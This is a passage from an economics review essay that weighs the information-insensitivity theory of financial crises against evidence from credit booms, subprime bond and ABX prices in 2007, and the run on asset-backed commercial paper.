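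The economist Alp Simsek found this hard to believe when he discussed an early draft at a conference. His *Discussion of "Collateral Crises" by Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordonez* (2011) traced it to the price of land, which in the model reflects only the oil that may be underneath. In a real market, buyers would also pay for the land's usefulness as collateral in later years. If people expected a shock, proof that a plot was good would be especially valuable just before it, so many owners would want that proof. Ignorance could then last only if drilling was very expensive. But if it was that expensive, lenders wouldn't drill after the shock either, and there would be no crisis. Simsek thought the main result was more convincing if the shock came as a surprise, which he considered a reasonable assumption.

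### How much a planner would examine

Whether private lenders examine too little also depends on the price of land. The result of drilling stays useful until the plot's next redraw, perhaps many years later, but the firm that pays for it borrows only once and then sells the land. Good land sells for 15 and bad land for nothing, so an examined plot sells for the same amount on average as an unexamined one, and the sale doesn't reward the firm for drilling.

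A planner who cared about later generations would also count the later loans. If β is the weight the planner gives to next year's output relative to this year's, and λ is the chance that a plot escapes a redraw, the planner would decide as if drilling cost only γ(1 − βλ), and would drill on some plots that private lenders leave alone. A government could lead private lenders to the same choices by paying a share βλ of the drilling cost. With β at 0.95 and λ at 0.9, the subsidy would be about 86 percent of that cost.

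Even so, the planner would not always end the ignorance. Drilling on an average plot uses up 0.35 and carries an 8 percent chance that a productive firm loses its loan. It helps only if a shock comes later, when land known to be good still supports a full loan. In the example, again with β at 0.95, the planner would examine average plots only if the chance of the 10 percent shock was above roughly 16 percent a year. Below that, the planner would accept an occasional crisis in exchange for more output in the other years. Gorton and Ordoñez compare this to leaving the punch bowl at the party but putting less punch in it.

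Simsek also doubted the welfare results, for the same reason. If the price of land included its future use as collateral, owners would receive some of the benefit that the model leaves to the planner.

### Whether the boom pays for waste

Every project in the model is worth funding, so every loan against bad land adds to output. Drilling can reveal that a firm's land has no oil, but not that its project is a bad idea. This assumption rules out booms that finance waste, which is a large part of why ignorance looks so attractive in the model. Simsek pointed out that information can be useful when it guides investment.

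*Collateral Booms and Information Depletion* (Asriyan, Laeven and Martín, 2022) models lenders who fund projects, some of which let the owner run off with the proceeds. Lenders can protect themselves by paying an expert to screen a project or by taking collateral such as real estate. When real estate prices rise, more firms can borrow without screening. Their expansion pushes up wages, which makes screened projects less profitable. Output grows while the stock of screened projects shrinks. When prices fall, the economy is short of both collateral and information, and the information takes time to rebuild. In this model the crisis leads to more screening, whereas in *Collateral Crises* the prospect of examination causes the crisis.

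As evidence of waste, Asriyan and colleagues cite Sebastian Doerr's finding that the American housing boom of the 2000s moved capital and workers toward less productive firms. In their own test on US firms, they found that the more a firm's real estate was worth, the shorter its relationship with its main lender tended to be. They use the length of the relationship to measure how well the lender knows the firm, which it does only roughly at best.

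In their model, however, people foresee that a screened project will be valuable in a bust, and its owner can collect that value. Private lenders therefore don't screen too little. If anything, there is too much screening, because owners ignore how screening their projects crowds out others. The disagreement with Gorton and Ordoñez about policy thus depends largely on whether the people who pay for information can profit from it later.

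### Good booms and bad booms

Gorton and Ordoñez later dropped the assumption that all projects are equally good. Their 2016 paper, *Good Booms, Bad Booms*, studied 34 countries, half advanced and half emerging economies, from 1960 to 2010. They counted a boom as starting with three straight years of growth in private-sector credit relative to GDP, averaging more than 5 percent a year, and ending once there had been at least two years without growth. They found 87 booms, which lasted nearly 11 years on average. The paper classes 34 of them as bad booms, because a banking crisis occurred within three years of their end, and the other 53 as good booms.

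| Average | Bad booms (34) | Good booms (53) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in credit per year | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity per year | 0.47% | 1.17% |
| Growth in output per hour worked per year | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Length | 11.8 years | 10.0 years |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labor don't explain. The gaps in the two productivity measures are statistically significant, but those in credit growth and boom length are not. Longer booms were therefore not clearly more likely to end in a crisis. *Collateral Crises* predicts that a long boom makes a crisis worse when a shock comes, and this finding neither contradicts nor supports that prediction.

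To explain the productivity gap, Gorton and Ordoñez assume that good projects are scarce. As more firms borrow, more of them have to take projects that will probably fail, and lenders are more likely to end up with the land. This raises f in the earlier paper's formula, and with it the value of drilling. With the earlier numbers, where f was 40 percent, average land would no longer support a full loan once f rose above 62.5 percent. A boom can then end in a crisis without an outside shock, unless new technology keeps improving the projects. The decline in quality makes the boom fragile but not wasteful, because even the worst projects in this model are worth funding.

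Gorton and Ordoñez's main finding, the productivity gap between the two kinds of boom, depends on one way of dating booms. When they instead used the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a common way to separate a trend from the fluctuations around it, they found only 44 booms, about half as long, and the gap disappeared. They argue, plausibly, that the filter treats the early years of a long boom as part of the trend, and that the two kinds of boom already differ in those years. Also, when they tried to predict the year of a crisis, credit growth helped, but growth in total factor productivity did not reliably improve the prediction.

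In *Information Dynamics and Macro Fluctuations* (2023), Chousakos, Gorton and Ordoñez moved closer to the view that some information is useful during a boom. In their model, learning about individual firms' productivity can soften or prevent the crisis caused by suddenly learning about collateral.

### Do lenders know less in good years?

It is hard to observe lenders losing knowledge about collateral, because nobody records what lenders don't know. In a January 2012 draft, Gorton and Ordoñez reasoned that if firms come to look more alike during a boom, their stock returns should differ less. Across 29 American business expansions between 1863 and 2010, the spread of returns tended to shrink more when bank assets grew more, but the correlation was only −0.23, and −0.09 after 1914. They left this test out of the version they completed that October.

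Howes and Weitzner (2025) used better data in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*. Large American banks must give the Federal Reserve their own estimate of each corporate borrower's chance of default. Howes and Weitzner compared these estimates with what happened to loans of at least $1 million, using data from late 2014 onward. The banks were better at telling future defaulters from other borrowers when local unemployment was high, and worse where house prices were rising fast.

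Banks seem to have made more effort in hard times, though weak firms may also have been easier to spot. The improvement was greatest for new loans, large loans and loans with high expected losses, where a bank has the most to gain from looking closely. However, the study covers banks judging companies they lend to directly. A money fund buying commercial paper had far less contact with the people whose mortgages backed it.

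## Subprime bond prices after two Bear Stearns funds failed

The investment bank Bear Stearns ran two hedge funds that had bought mostly highly rated securities that depended on subprime mortgages, largely with money borrowed through repos. When the securities lost value in the spring of 2007, investors asked for their money back and lenders demanded more collateral. In June, Merrill Lynch, one of the lenders, seized about $850 million of the funds' collateral and tried to sell it. On June 22, Bear Stearns offered to lend the older fund up to $3.2 billion. In mid-July, the bank told investors that this fund had lost about 90% of its value and that the newer one, which had borrowed more heavily, had nothing left. Both filed for bankruptcy on July 31.

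These sums were small relative to the markets involved, but many other investors held similar securities with similar ratings. Holmstrom treats the failures as the moment when debt that hardly anyone had investigated became worth investigating, and his main evidence is a chart of bond prices.

### Bonds with the same rating drift apart

The chart comes from *Determinants of Asset-Backed Security Prices in Crisis Periods* (Perraudin and Wu, 2008). It covers AA-rated home equity tranches, a class of bonds backed largely by subprime loans, from August 2006 to January 2008. Perraudin and Wu examined how far each bond's price was from the market price of a typical bond with the same rating and a similar payment schedule.

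Their model treats ratings as rungs on a ladder. Each year a bond has some chance of moving up, moving down or defaulting, and these chances determine Q, the probability that it has not defaulted by a given date. If c is a payment due on that date, P is today's value of a dollar certain to arrive then, and γ is the fraction that holders recover after a default, the bond's price is the sum over all its payments of

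c × P × [γ + (1 − γ) × Q]

Every month, Perraudin and Wu chose the chances that brought the model's prices as close as possible to the actual prices of all the bonds. The residual is a bond's actual price minus its model price. Because they refitted the model each month, a fall in price shared by all AA bonds would lower their model prices too and leave the residuals small. Large residuals mean that bonds with the same rating have diverged in price.

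In 2006 the AA residuals were close to zero. By January 2008 they ranged from −40 to +30, on bonds with a face value of about 100. Holmstrom suspects that traders had mostly relied on ratings and a few common sources, and that after the funds failed, each turned to private knowledge and experience. The public news made their beliefs diverge instead of leading them to agree on a lower price.

If the bonds' prices had all fallen together, the evidence for the information theory would have been weaker. Investors could have decided that all subprime loans were worse than they had thought while still treating AA bonds as interchangeable. They would have lost money but had little to gain from studying the loans behind a particular bond.

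The shape of a tranche's payoff explains why bonds that used to look alike can differ sharply in value after bad news. *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis* (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021) describes a 2006 deal with an AA tranche that would start to lose money when losses on the pool passed 12.5 percent and be wiped out at 15.3 percent. Suppose investors expect losses of 5 percent on one such pool and 9 percent on another. Both tranches should pay in full, so the difference between the pools doesn't matter. If bad news adds 6 points to both estimates, the first tranche is still safe at 11 percent but the second is almost worthless at 15 percent, so knowing which pool backs a bond is now worth nearly the bond's full price.

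However, the prices in this example would separate even if everyone knew both estimates from the start. The scatter therefore shows that differences between pools had begun to matter, but not that some traders knew more about them than others.

Holmstrom describes the prices as those of bilateral trades, but Perraudin and Wu used monthly prices that Merrill Lynch supplied for the bonds in its own index. The data had one price per bond, so the chart shows that one dealer valued different bonds differently. It does not directly show whether traders disagreed about the same bond.

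Some of the price differences came from facts anyone could look up. Bonds issued in 2006 and 2007 sold at large discounts to older bonds with the same rating, and by early 2008 the discount on A-rated bonds was more than 30 points. Perraudin and Wu tested the year of issue, recent downgrades, the issuer's financial condition and other measures. Together, these explained about 24 percent of the price variation among AA bonds from June 2007 onward. The rest could reflect private judgments, public details of the loans that the test left out, or poor price quotes.

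The discount on downgraded bonds is better evidence that investors had stopped trusting ratings. A bond that has just dropped to AA might sell for more than other AA bonds if buyers accept the new rating and think it only just missed the higher one. Perraudin and Wu found this premium among AA bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes during a slump in that market from 2002 to 2004. In 2007, recently downgraded AA home equity bonds sold for less than other AA bonds, as if buyers expected the agencies to cut them again.

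The residuals also grew in the earlier slump, and new issues of manufactured-housing bonds dried up, but investors did not start to demand much more compensation for holding hard-to-sell bonds in general. Prices can therefore scatter without a wider panic. The change in 2007 was less abrupt than Holmstrom's account suggests. Perraudin and Wu describe residuals that grew gradually from May and June onward, so the growth began at about the time the funds got into trouble and continued long after they failed.

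### The ABX index

Most subprime bonds traded too rarely for anyone to follow their prices daily. From 2006, traders could instead watch the ABX, a family of indexes based on credit default swaps. A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer for losses on the bond. Each ABX index covered 20 tranches with the same initial rating, from deals issued in the same six months. There were four of these six-month groups, called vintages, and each had five indexes, with ratings from AAA down to BBB−.

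At an ABX price of 100, or par, the insurance buyer paid only the regular premium. At 95, the buyer also paid 5 percent of the insured amount up front, so a falling index meant that insurance was becoming more expensive. The swaps traded more often than the bonds, and many banks used swap prices to value their holdings.

The AAA indexes stayed close to par until the Bear Stearns funds collapsed in July 2007. They then dropped, and fell further after the French bank BNP Paribas stopped redemptions from some of its funds in August. Newer vintages fell most. In early 2010, after a partial recovery, the four AAA indexes stood at about 88, 57, 46 and 44, from the oldest vintage to the newest. The newest had started trading only in July 2007, so it had almost no calm period.

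Holmstrom, drawing on earlier work by Gorton, gives two reasons for the order. While house prices were rising, many borrowers refinanced and repaid their old loans, which gave the senior tranches of older deals a thicker cushion against losses. Newer deals had no time to benefit, and strong demand for collateral may also have led their makers to include worse loans. All four indexes had started with the same AAA rating, so traders were now distinguishing between bonds that had been rated the same. This took little investigation, since a bond's date of issue is public.

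The lower-rated indexes weakened months earlier. Saleuddin and Jansson report that one was trading below 75 in February 2007, after banks announced their first losses on subprime loans. Gorton and Metrick also date the subprime market's decline to early 2007, although signs of strain in lending between banks appeared only in August.

This order is to be expected from the structure of the deals, since the lowest tranches take losses first. A AAA investor could watch the lower-rated indexes fall all spring and still reasonably think that the tranches below would absorb the losses. The market therefore switched to scrutiny in stages, with investors in the riskiest tranches needing to look at the loans first and those in safer tranches later.

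The lowest tranches soon became insensitive to information again, because once traders were sure that a BBB tranche would lose all its principal, further bad news about its mortgages could hardly lower its value. Saleuddin and Jansson found that by 2008 the price of insuring such a tranche depended mainly on how many more premiums the seller would collect before having to pay out. Of the 160 BBB and BBB− bonds in the indexes, only three had any principal left in October 2020.

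### Were the prices too low?

In *The Bear's Lair*, Stanton and Wallace (2011) found that AAA prices during the crisis were too low for any reasonable assumption about defaults, and that changes in those prices were only weakly related to how well borrowers were keeping up their payments. These findings suggest that the price falls did not reflect what traders were learning about mortgages.

Saleuddin and Jansson object that the simplest version of this calculation gives losses too little time to build up, because it assumes that every mortgage still sound after one year is then repaid in full. They extended it to five years, assuming that 18 percent of the loans default each year, that half of each defaulted loan is lost, and that 10 percent of borrowers repay early each year. The AAA tranches in the second-oldest index were then worth nothing, or 48 if the calculation ran for three years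 instead of five. The market price in mid-2009 was about 33.

This reply depends heavily on how much protection the tranches had. Over five years at those rates, the pool would lose about 33 percent of its value. To get their results, Saleuddin and Jansson must have assumed that the tranches would start losing money when pool losses reached about 13 percent. In their own data, protection averaged about 36 percent of the remaining loans between 2008 and 2010, and with that much protection the same formula gives no loss. If each default cost 70 percent of the loan, however, the tranches would be worth about 40 even with the thicker protection. Analysts at the time expected losses of 60 to 80 percent on each default among slightly newer loans. A price of 33 was therefore very pessimistic, but not clearly impossible.

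Later events support a similar judgment. In March 2008, market prices implied that loans made in late 2006 would lose about 31 percent of their value, which JPMorgan analysts thought too gloomy. A decade later, Moody's expected the final loss to be close to 38 percent. Prices kept falling until early 2009. Saleuddin and Jansson accept that prices were by then too low in hindsight, but point out that traders could not have counted on the government rescue that followed.

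Bond prices also depend on more than expected losses. Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of "The Bear's lair"*, noted that investors were paying unusually high prices for protection against disasters of every kind. At one point it cost more than 1 percent a year to insure the safest slice of a pool of corporate debt. By his estimate, that slice would suffer losses only if more than 60 percent of the country's creditworthy large companies defaulted. The banks and funds that might have bought cheap AAA bonds were also short of money. Some of the fall in the ABX therefore had little to do with new information about subprime mortgages.

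Holmstrom concludes from Stanton and Wallace that traders could recognize differences in quality but struggled to get the level of prices right. This fits the information theory, since fear of adverse selection also lowers what buyers will offer. But it also makes the theory harder to test with these prices, because the theory is consistent with both accurate prices and prices that were far too low.

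### What investors knew beforehand

Evidence from the calm period also poses a difficulty for the theory. Holmstrom suggests that credit ratings use broad grades so that roughly equal collateral will look equal to everyone, which helps keep buyers and sellers equally ignorant. But he acknowledges a 2009 paper by Manuel Adelino, which found that investors in mortgage securities had valuable information beyond the ratings. This is unsurprising for lower-rated tranches, which had thin cushions against losses. It would be more damaging if buyers of AAA tranches had such information, because the theory says they had no reason to acquire it.

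The ratings contained some information about the risk of the loans. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (2010) that deals with riskier mortgages had a smaller share of highly rated securities. An investor who relied on a rating was relying on someone else's examination of the loans, even if that examination turned out to be too lenient.

### A crash without new investigation

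Prices can also fall suddenly without anyone deciding to investigate. *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) presents a model in which people already hold pieces of bad news but keep to their routines, so others don't learn it. When the news gets bad enough, some of them change what they are doing. Everyone else infers the bad news from this change and reacts at once.

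The Bear Stearns episode fits this story fairly well. A fund can keep valuing its bonds at old prices until its lenders force a sale, which reveals what buyers will pay. Holmstrom replies that such a model can produce a sudden drop in price, but not the scatter in AA bond prices or the near-complete halt in new issues.

The scatter in prices is the weaker half of this reply, because a single piece of public news can move the prices of bonds with different cushions and different loans by different amounts. The halt in new issues is harder to explain by trapped news alone. Once the news is out, sellers should be able to find buyers at a lower price, unless buyers suspect they are being offered the worst of what is left. For subprime bonds, a simpler explanation is that few people wanted to make new subprime loans when house prices were falling. But Holmstrom's figures show sharp drops in new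 issues of all kinds of asset-backed securities, not just those backed by home loans. Either buyers had begun to doubt collateral unrelated to housing, or they could no longer borrow to buy the securities.

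## The run on asset-backed commercial paper in late 2007

Lenders to ABCP programs showed little concern when the two Bear Stearns funds failed. Structured investment vehicles, or SIVs, were among the most vulnerable programs because they held long-term securities and no bank had promised to repay all their lenders. Yet their commercial paper in the US market grew from $65 billion at the end of May 2007 to $84 billion at the end of July. In July they borrowed overnight at only about 0.05 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate for loans between banks. That month, Moody's published a report on them titled "SIVs: An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom".

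By the end of December, SIVs had $15 billion of paper left, and the ABCP market as a whole had shrunk by 30 percent.

### Who would pay if lenders left

An ABCP program that can't find new lenders has to sell its assets or turn to whoever promised backup funding. The table, based on data from Covitz and colleagues, shows how the main types of program differed in their assets and backers. The last three columns give the paper outstanding in billions of dollars at the end of each month.

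| Program type | Holdings | Backup funding | Programs | July | August | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-seller | Customer bills and loans from many firms | Full, usually from a bank | 98 | 525 | 503 | 469 |
| Single-seller, other than mortgages | One firm's credit-card or auto loans | Implied support from that firm | 40 | 126 | 79 | 51 |
| Single-seller, mortgages | One lender's mortgages | Implied support from that lender | 11 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
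| Securities arbitrage | Highly rated long-term securities | Full, from a bank | 35 | 148 | 120 | 102 |
| SIV | Highly rated long-term securities | Little or none | 35 | 84 | 70 | 15 |
| CDO | Highly rated long-term securities | Partial | 36 | 47 | 39 | 27 |
| Hybrid and other | Mixed | Varied | 84 | 210 | 160 | 151 |

Collateralized debt obligation (CDO) programs resembled SIVs, except that nobody actively managed their holdings. SIVs had almost $400 billion in assets, of which American commercial paper funded only about a fifth. Longer-term notes funded most of the rest, and junior debt took the first losses. SIV managers planned to sell securities to repay any lenders who withdrew. Under an SIV's contracts, a trustee could also take control and sell everything if the securities lost value quickly.

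Many single-seller programs and some multi-seller ones instead protected themselves against a sudden loss of funding by selling extendible paper. This let them delay repaying their lenders, usually for up to 60 days, in return for a penalty rate agreed in advance.

The most common form of bank support was the liquidity guarantee, under which a bank agreed to repay maturing paper in full unless the program's assets were already in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that these guarantees covered 61 percent of the $1.24 trillion of ABCP outstanding worldwide at the start of 2007. Lenders could nearly always be repaid before a guarantee lapsed, because the contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a rating below investment grade or a high rate of late payments, and half of the paper fell due within 28 days. The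 guarantees therefore largely protected lenders against bad assets, although nominally they covered only a shortage of cash.

Regulators in most countries accepted the distinction between cash shortages and bad assets, and required banks to hold at most a tenth of the usual capital, and sometimes none, against a liquidity guarantee. Spanish and Portuguese regulators required the full amount, and banks in those countries sponsored no programs.

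A lender who held guaranteed paper had hardly any reason to study the mortgages behind it, because their value mattered only if the bank could not honor its guarantee.

### August 2007

On August 6, the mortgage lender American Home Mortgage filed for bankruptcy, and its ABCP program, Broadhollow, became one of three mortgage lenders' programs to extend the maturity of their paper that day. The penalty rate on Broadhollow's paper was well below what the market soon demanded. The delay was a serious problem for a money market fund that promises its customers cash on any day, even if the program eventually paid in full.

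On August 9, BNP Paribas stopped redemptions from three funds that held American mortgage securities. It said that some assets no longer had buyers and that it could not value them fairly, "regardless of their quality or credit rating". The bank reported no new findings about the mortgages, but the public learned that a large professional investor could no longer value highly rated securities.

Within a day, according to Acharya and colleagues, the interest rate on overnight ABCP rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points above the federal funds rate, the rate for overnight loans between American banks. The European Central Bank lent $130 billion to banks on August 9 and another $84 billion the next day, when the Federal Reserve also announced that it would supply funds.

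On August 14, Canada's ABCP market seized up, and some banks there reportedly refused to provide emergency money, apparently because their agreements covered less than American ones did. Two days later, Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, drew on its credit lines. The Federal Reserve then cut the rate on its direct loans to banks by half a point. Two SIVs defaulted after the cut, and on August 24 the Fed made clear that banks could use good-quality ABCP as collateral for those loans.

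No ABCP program defaulted between 2001 and July 2007. By the end of 2007, five had defaulted, and their paper made up about 4 percent of the market. Another 19 had extended the maturity of their paper.

On August 16, J.P. Morgan published a guide called "An ABCP Cheat Sheet" in response, it said, to numerous inquiries from inside and outside the short-term credit markets. The bank warned that "ABCP is a complex investment that would take volumes to explain completely". The timing suggests that many holders had relied on ratings until then and knew little about what they owned.

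Money market funds, the largest group of buyers, had cash to lend but chose not to lend it to these programs. Covitz and colleagues note that flows into and out of the funds stayed fairly stable through December.

### Counting the runs

Covitz and colleagues obtained records of all 693,762 ABCP sales that 349 programs made in the United States in 2007. They also had weekly figures on how much each program owed and when the debt was due.

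To identify runs in these records, they counted a program as entering a run in any week when more than 10 percent of its paper fell due and it sold no new paper. The run lasted until the program sold new paper again. They left out weeks in which a program sold nothing but had little to repay, since it may not have needed money.

Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs met this definition in any week. The share passed 30 percent in September, and by the end of the year it was about 40 percent, or more than 120 programs. Some of the late increase may be seasonal, because programs often sell less paper in the last days of December.

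The few programs that met the definition of a run earlier in the year had usually recovered quickly. In a typical week between January and July, 20 to 50 percent of them sold paper again. That rate fell below 10 percent in early August and was close to zero by December.

Total ABCP outstanding fell by about $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion by the end of December. The average extra interest on overnight paper rose to 0.47 percentage points in August, from between 0.02 and 0.06 points in each month from January to July. Lenders who stayed also made shorter loans. Paper with a term under 10 days made up 82 percent of new sales in August and September, up from 66 percent earlier in the year.

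The definition of a run can't distinguish a program that found no lenders from one that thought the price too high. It also misses programs that sold a little paper but much less than they needed. Prices help with the first problem. If programs had stopped selling because they had found cheaper funding elsewhere, similar programs should have been able to borrow cheaply. But the types of program that stopped selling most often generally also paid the most when they did borrow.

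### General flight and careful choice

Covitz and colleagues examined how far lenders distinguished between programs by estimating the chance that a program would be in a run in a given week. They based the estimate on the program's type, rating and kind of sponsor, and on whether its paper was extendible, and let the effect of each trait change from month to month. They also included a separate effect for each week. A large week effect means that runs were more common that week than the programs' traits could explain.

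From the start, a program's likelihood of being in a run varied with its traits. In August, an SIV was about 27 percentage points more likely to be in a run than an otherwise similar program in the "hybrid and other" group, and by December the gap was 57 points. Issuing extendible paper added 35 points to the likelihood in August and 49 in December. A rating below the top grade added 46 points in August.

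SIVs and securities arbitrage programs both held highly rated long-term securities, with similar shares in private mortgage securities, but only the securities arbitrage programs had a bank's promise to cover all their paper. In September, securities arbitrage programs were 20 percentage points less likely to be in a run than the "hybrid and other" group, while SIVs were 20 percentage points more likely.

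Acharya and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted programs by their guarantees. Their estimates imply that, for a typical program with a liquidity guarantee, the amount of paper outstanding was about 19 percent lower in the four months after August 9 than in the four months before. For SIVs and programs with extendible paper, it was about 60 percent lower. Much of the gap remained when they allowed for differences in assets and sponsors.

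Lenders also pulled back from the market generally, beyond what these differences explain. The week effect was about 11 points in the week that began on August 9 and reached 25 points by the end of the month. It stayed between 15 and 25 points in September, and from October it was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Covitz and colleagues conclude that runs were partly indiscriminate in August and September, and that lenders then became more selective.

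The statistics support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The estimated week effects averaged about 20 points in September and 18.5 in November, so they hardly fell. They lost statistical significance mainly because the later estimates were less precise. Also, a program that lost its lenders in August and never sold paper again counts as being in a run every week until December, so the later week effects partly reflect lenders' withdrawal in August.

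The raw amounts and prices give clearer evidence that lenders became more selective. In August, securities arbitrage programs lost 19 percent of their paper and SIVs lost 17 percent, so bank support made no visible difference. Over the next two months, securities arbitrage programs regained $20 billion while SIVs lost another $41 billion. SIVs and multi-seller programs both paid 0.44 percentage points of extra interest on overnight paper in August, but in December SIVs paid 1.11 points and multi-seller programs paid 0.41.

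Most ABCP programs could still borrow even at the end of the year, so lenders had not rejected the whole class. Multi-seller programs, the largest group, lost only about a tenth of their paper. But for several weeks, lenders charged every type of program much more and stopped lending to many programs that they might otherwise have kept funding. They were to some extent suspicious of ABCP as a category, since unsecured commercial paper, which companies sell without setting assets aside, had no such run in 2007.

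It makes sense for a lender to withdraw this broadly if leaving costs almost nothing. When overnight ABCP paid 0.05 percentage points more than the federal funds target rate, a fund holding $10 million of it earned about $14 a day in extra interest. Even at August's average spread, the extra interest was only about $130 a day. Hardly any investigation would be worth its cost for that return. In Dang and colleagues' model, a lender who hears bad news is offered a smaller loan or better terms, and then decides whether to investigate. A money fund in August 2007 could instead put its cash somewhere else for a week.

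### Leaving because others may leave

Lenders can also run when they have no doubts about the collateral. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known model of this kind of run in 1983. In their model, a bank's depositors can withdraw at any time, but its assets lose value if it has to sell them early.

Suppose a program owes $1 million to each of 100 lenders, all due today. Its assets will be worth $105 million if it can keep them, but would bring only $90 million if sold immediately. If every lender renews, the program can eventually repay them all. If every lender demands cash, the first 90 get their money and the last 10 get nothing. Each lender should therefore do what the others do, so either full renewal or a run can sustain itself, even if everyone knows exactly what the assets are worth.

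In his comment on Holmstrom's paper, von Thadden points out that the risk of lenders not renewing can come from worries about information but need not. In his theory with Antoine Martin and David Skeie, a run on a borrower requires two conditions. The borrower must be unable to survive the run, since otherwise no lender's money is in danger. Each lender must also be better off leaving if enough others leave. Bad news about collateral can set off such a run, but so can a change of mood or the expectation that lenders will run later.

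This freedom makes the explanation hard to test, since nearly any event could be the trigger. Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014), in *Dynamic debt runs and financial fragility*, used a version with a definite trigger and estimated it from the 2007 data. The program in their model has assets with a fundamental value y, which moves up and down at random and which everyone can see. It owes a total of D to many lenders whose loans fall due at different times. What matters to each lender is the ratio

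x = y / D

Lenders renew while x is above a threshold and refuse when it falls below. A lender whose loan matures today has to consider whether the lenders whose loans mature tomorrow will renew. If they refuse, the program may have to sell its assets at a discount before a lender who renews today can get out.

Lenders ask for more interest as x falls, and the higher rates add to the danger. If δ is the rate at which loans mature and R is the amount the program must promise in return for each new dollar, its debt grows at the rate

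δ × D × (R − 1)

A higher R makes D grow faster, which pushes x down further. Earlier lenders would also get a smaller share of the assets in a default, because newer lenders are owed more. Lenders foresee this and ask for higher rates sooner. Schroth and colleagues call this dilution risk and find that it usually makes runs more likely. Runs in the model begin while the program's assets are still worth more than its debts.

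The estimated model accounts for 73 percent of the fall in ABCP in the second half of 2007. It also nearly matches how sharply interest rates rose before runs on programs with weak guarantees. It fits programs with strong guarantees less well, predicting too many runs when rates are high.

In the model, small changes in a program's finances can have a large effect on the chance of a run. Late in a simulated crisis, a program has a 70 percent chance of a run within three months. If a forced sale would bring 92.9 percent of the assets' value instead of 92.0 percent, the chance falls to 39 percent. Reducing debt from 91.4 to 90.4 percent of assets has almost the same effect. The program could also get this effect by making the average term of its loans nearly three times as long, or by having a backup funding guarantee that lasts about five times as long.

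The result for guarantees can be consistent with the large differences between SIVs and fully backed programs, because a bank's promise to cover everything may well be worth more than five times as much as an SIV's partial line of credit. The percentages don't show which change would be cheapest to make.

### What could tell the explanations apart

In Schroth and colleagues' model, everyone already sees what the assets are worth, so nobody investigates them. The model's fit to the data therefore means that most of the fall in ABCP could have happened without a switch to scrutiny, but not that it did. They write that their method assumes the model is true, and that they did not set out to favor it over other explanations.

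The information theory could also explain one important part of their model, the maximum interest rate that programs can pay. Runs begin when rates reach that maximum. Without a maximum, the simulations produce no runs, because a high enough rate would always keep lenders from leaving. Schroth and colleagues estimate the maximum but don't know what sets it. One possibility is that money funds may not buy much paper without a top rating, which a program in trouble would lose. Another is adverse selection, in which lenders refuse a high rate because only programs with very poor assets would agree to pay it.

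Both explanations fit the protection that bank guarantees gave. A lender with a reliable guarantee gets paid whatever other lenders do, so it has no need to leave before them. The guarantee also makes knowing about the mortgages almost useless to the lender. Comparing SIVs with securities arbitrage programs shows that backup funding mattered, but not which of the two fears it relieved.

The size of the initial shock is also consistent with both explanations. The average of the ABX indexes for one vintage of subprime securities fell by about 20 points in the months before the runs became widespread. Mortgage-related assets were only about 9 percent of what ABCP programs held, so a fall of that size across all of them would have reduced the value of the programs' assets by less than 2 percent. The information theory can explain why such a small loss led to such a large reaction, because lenders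 did not know which programs had the losses. But in Schroth and colleagues' model, small losses are also enough to cause a run, at least on programs already near the threshold.

Programs that funded credit-card and auto loans are harder to explain with the information theory. Their outstanding paper fell by 37 percent in August, more than twice the percentage drop for SIVs, though they held few or no mortgages. Most single-seller programs had extendible paper and no formal bank support. Lenders seem to have worried about when they would be paid, which they could not have learned by investigating the loans.

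Covitz and colleagues also tried to explain the general flight by replacing the week effects with measures of market stress. In August and September, runs were more common in weeks when banks charged each other more for one-month loans, when more ABCP had short terms, and when more of it was already in default or extended. Falls in the AAA subprime index did not have the expected effect, and the estimate for those two months had the wrong sign. Covitz and colleagues suggest that lenders feared banks could not honor all their guarantees at once. This is plausible, since Citigroup alone sponsored $93 billion of ABCP, slightly more than its main regulatory capital. But the two months provide only nine weekly values of each measure, so several other series might have fitted just as well.

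Other observations favor the information theory. Lenders asked J.P. Morgan for explanations, and they later returned to some programs but not others. It is less clear why they would have distinguished between programs if they had left only because they feared that other lenders would leave. Covitz and colleagues suggest that better information helped, though they add that the Federal Reserve's lending may also have calmed investors.

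The switch may also have been less sudden than it appears from the August figures. A research summary from Cass Business School in London reports that the average term of a program's paper shortened before a run and leveled off about 25 weeks before the run began. Interest rates started to rise only after that. The summary describes the shortening as a "maturity rat race", in which each lender wants to be due for repayment before the others. If so, some lenders were preparing to leave months before the run, when interest rates had not yet risen.

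Covitz and colleagues changed their own emphasis over time. In their 2009 draft, they wrote that investors seemed in some cases to run only because they feared others would. In the abstract of the version published in 2013, they described the findings as consistent with the "asymmetric information framework" for banking panics, in which depositors can't tell which banks are weak.

Studies of ordinary banks also give mixed answers. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used payments between banks to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023, most of which survived. Large institutional depositors drove the withdrawals. Weak finances made a run more likely, but many banks with similar weaknesses escaped, and the banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded. Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence of coordination.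 Every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others see it too.

*Bank Failures* (2026) gives more weight to the banks' own condition. Before the United States had deposit insurance, creditors of failed banks recovered an average of 75 percent of what they were owed, and recoveries were also low at banks that had suffered runs. If runs had mostly destroyed sound banks, creditors should have recovered more, unless winding up the banks was very wasteful. The paper concludes that runs mainly triggered the failure of banks that were already insolvent.

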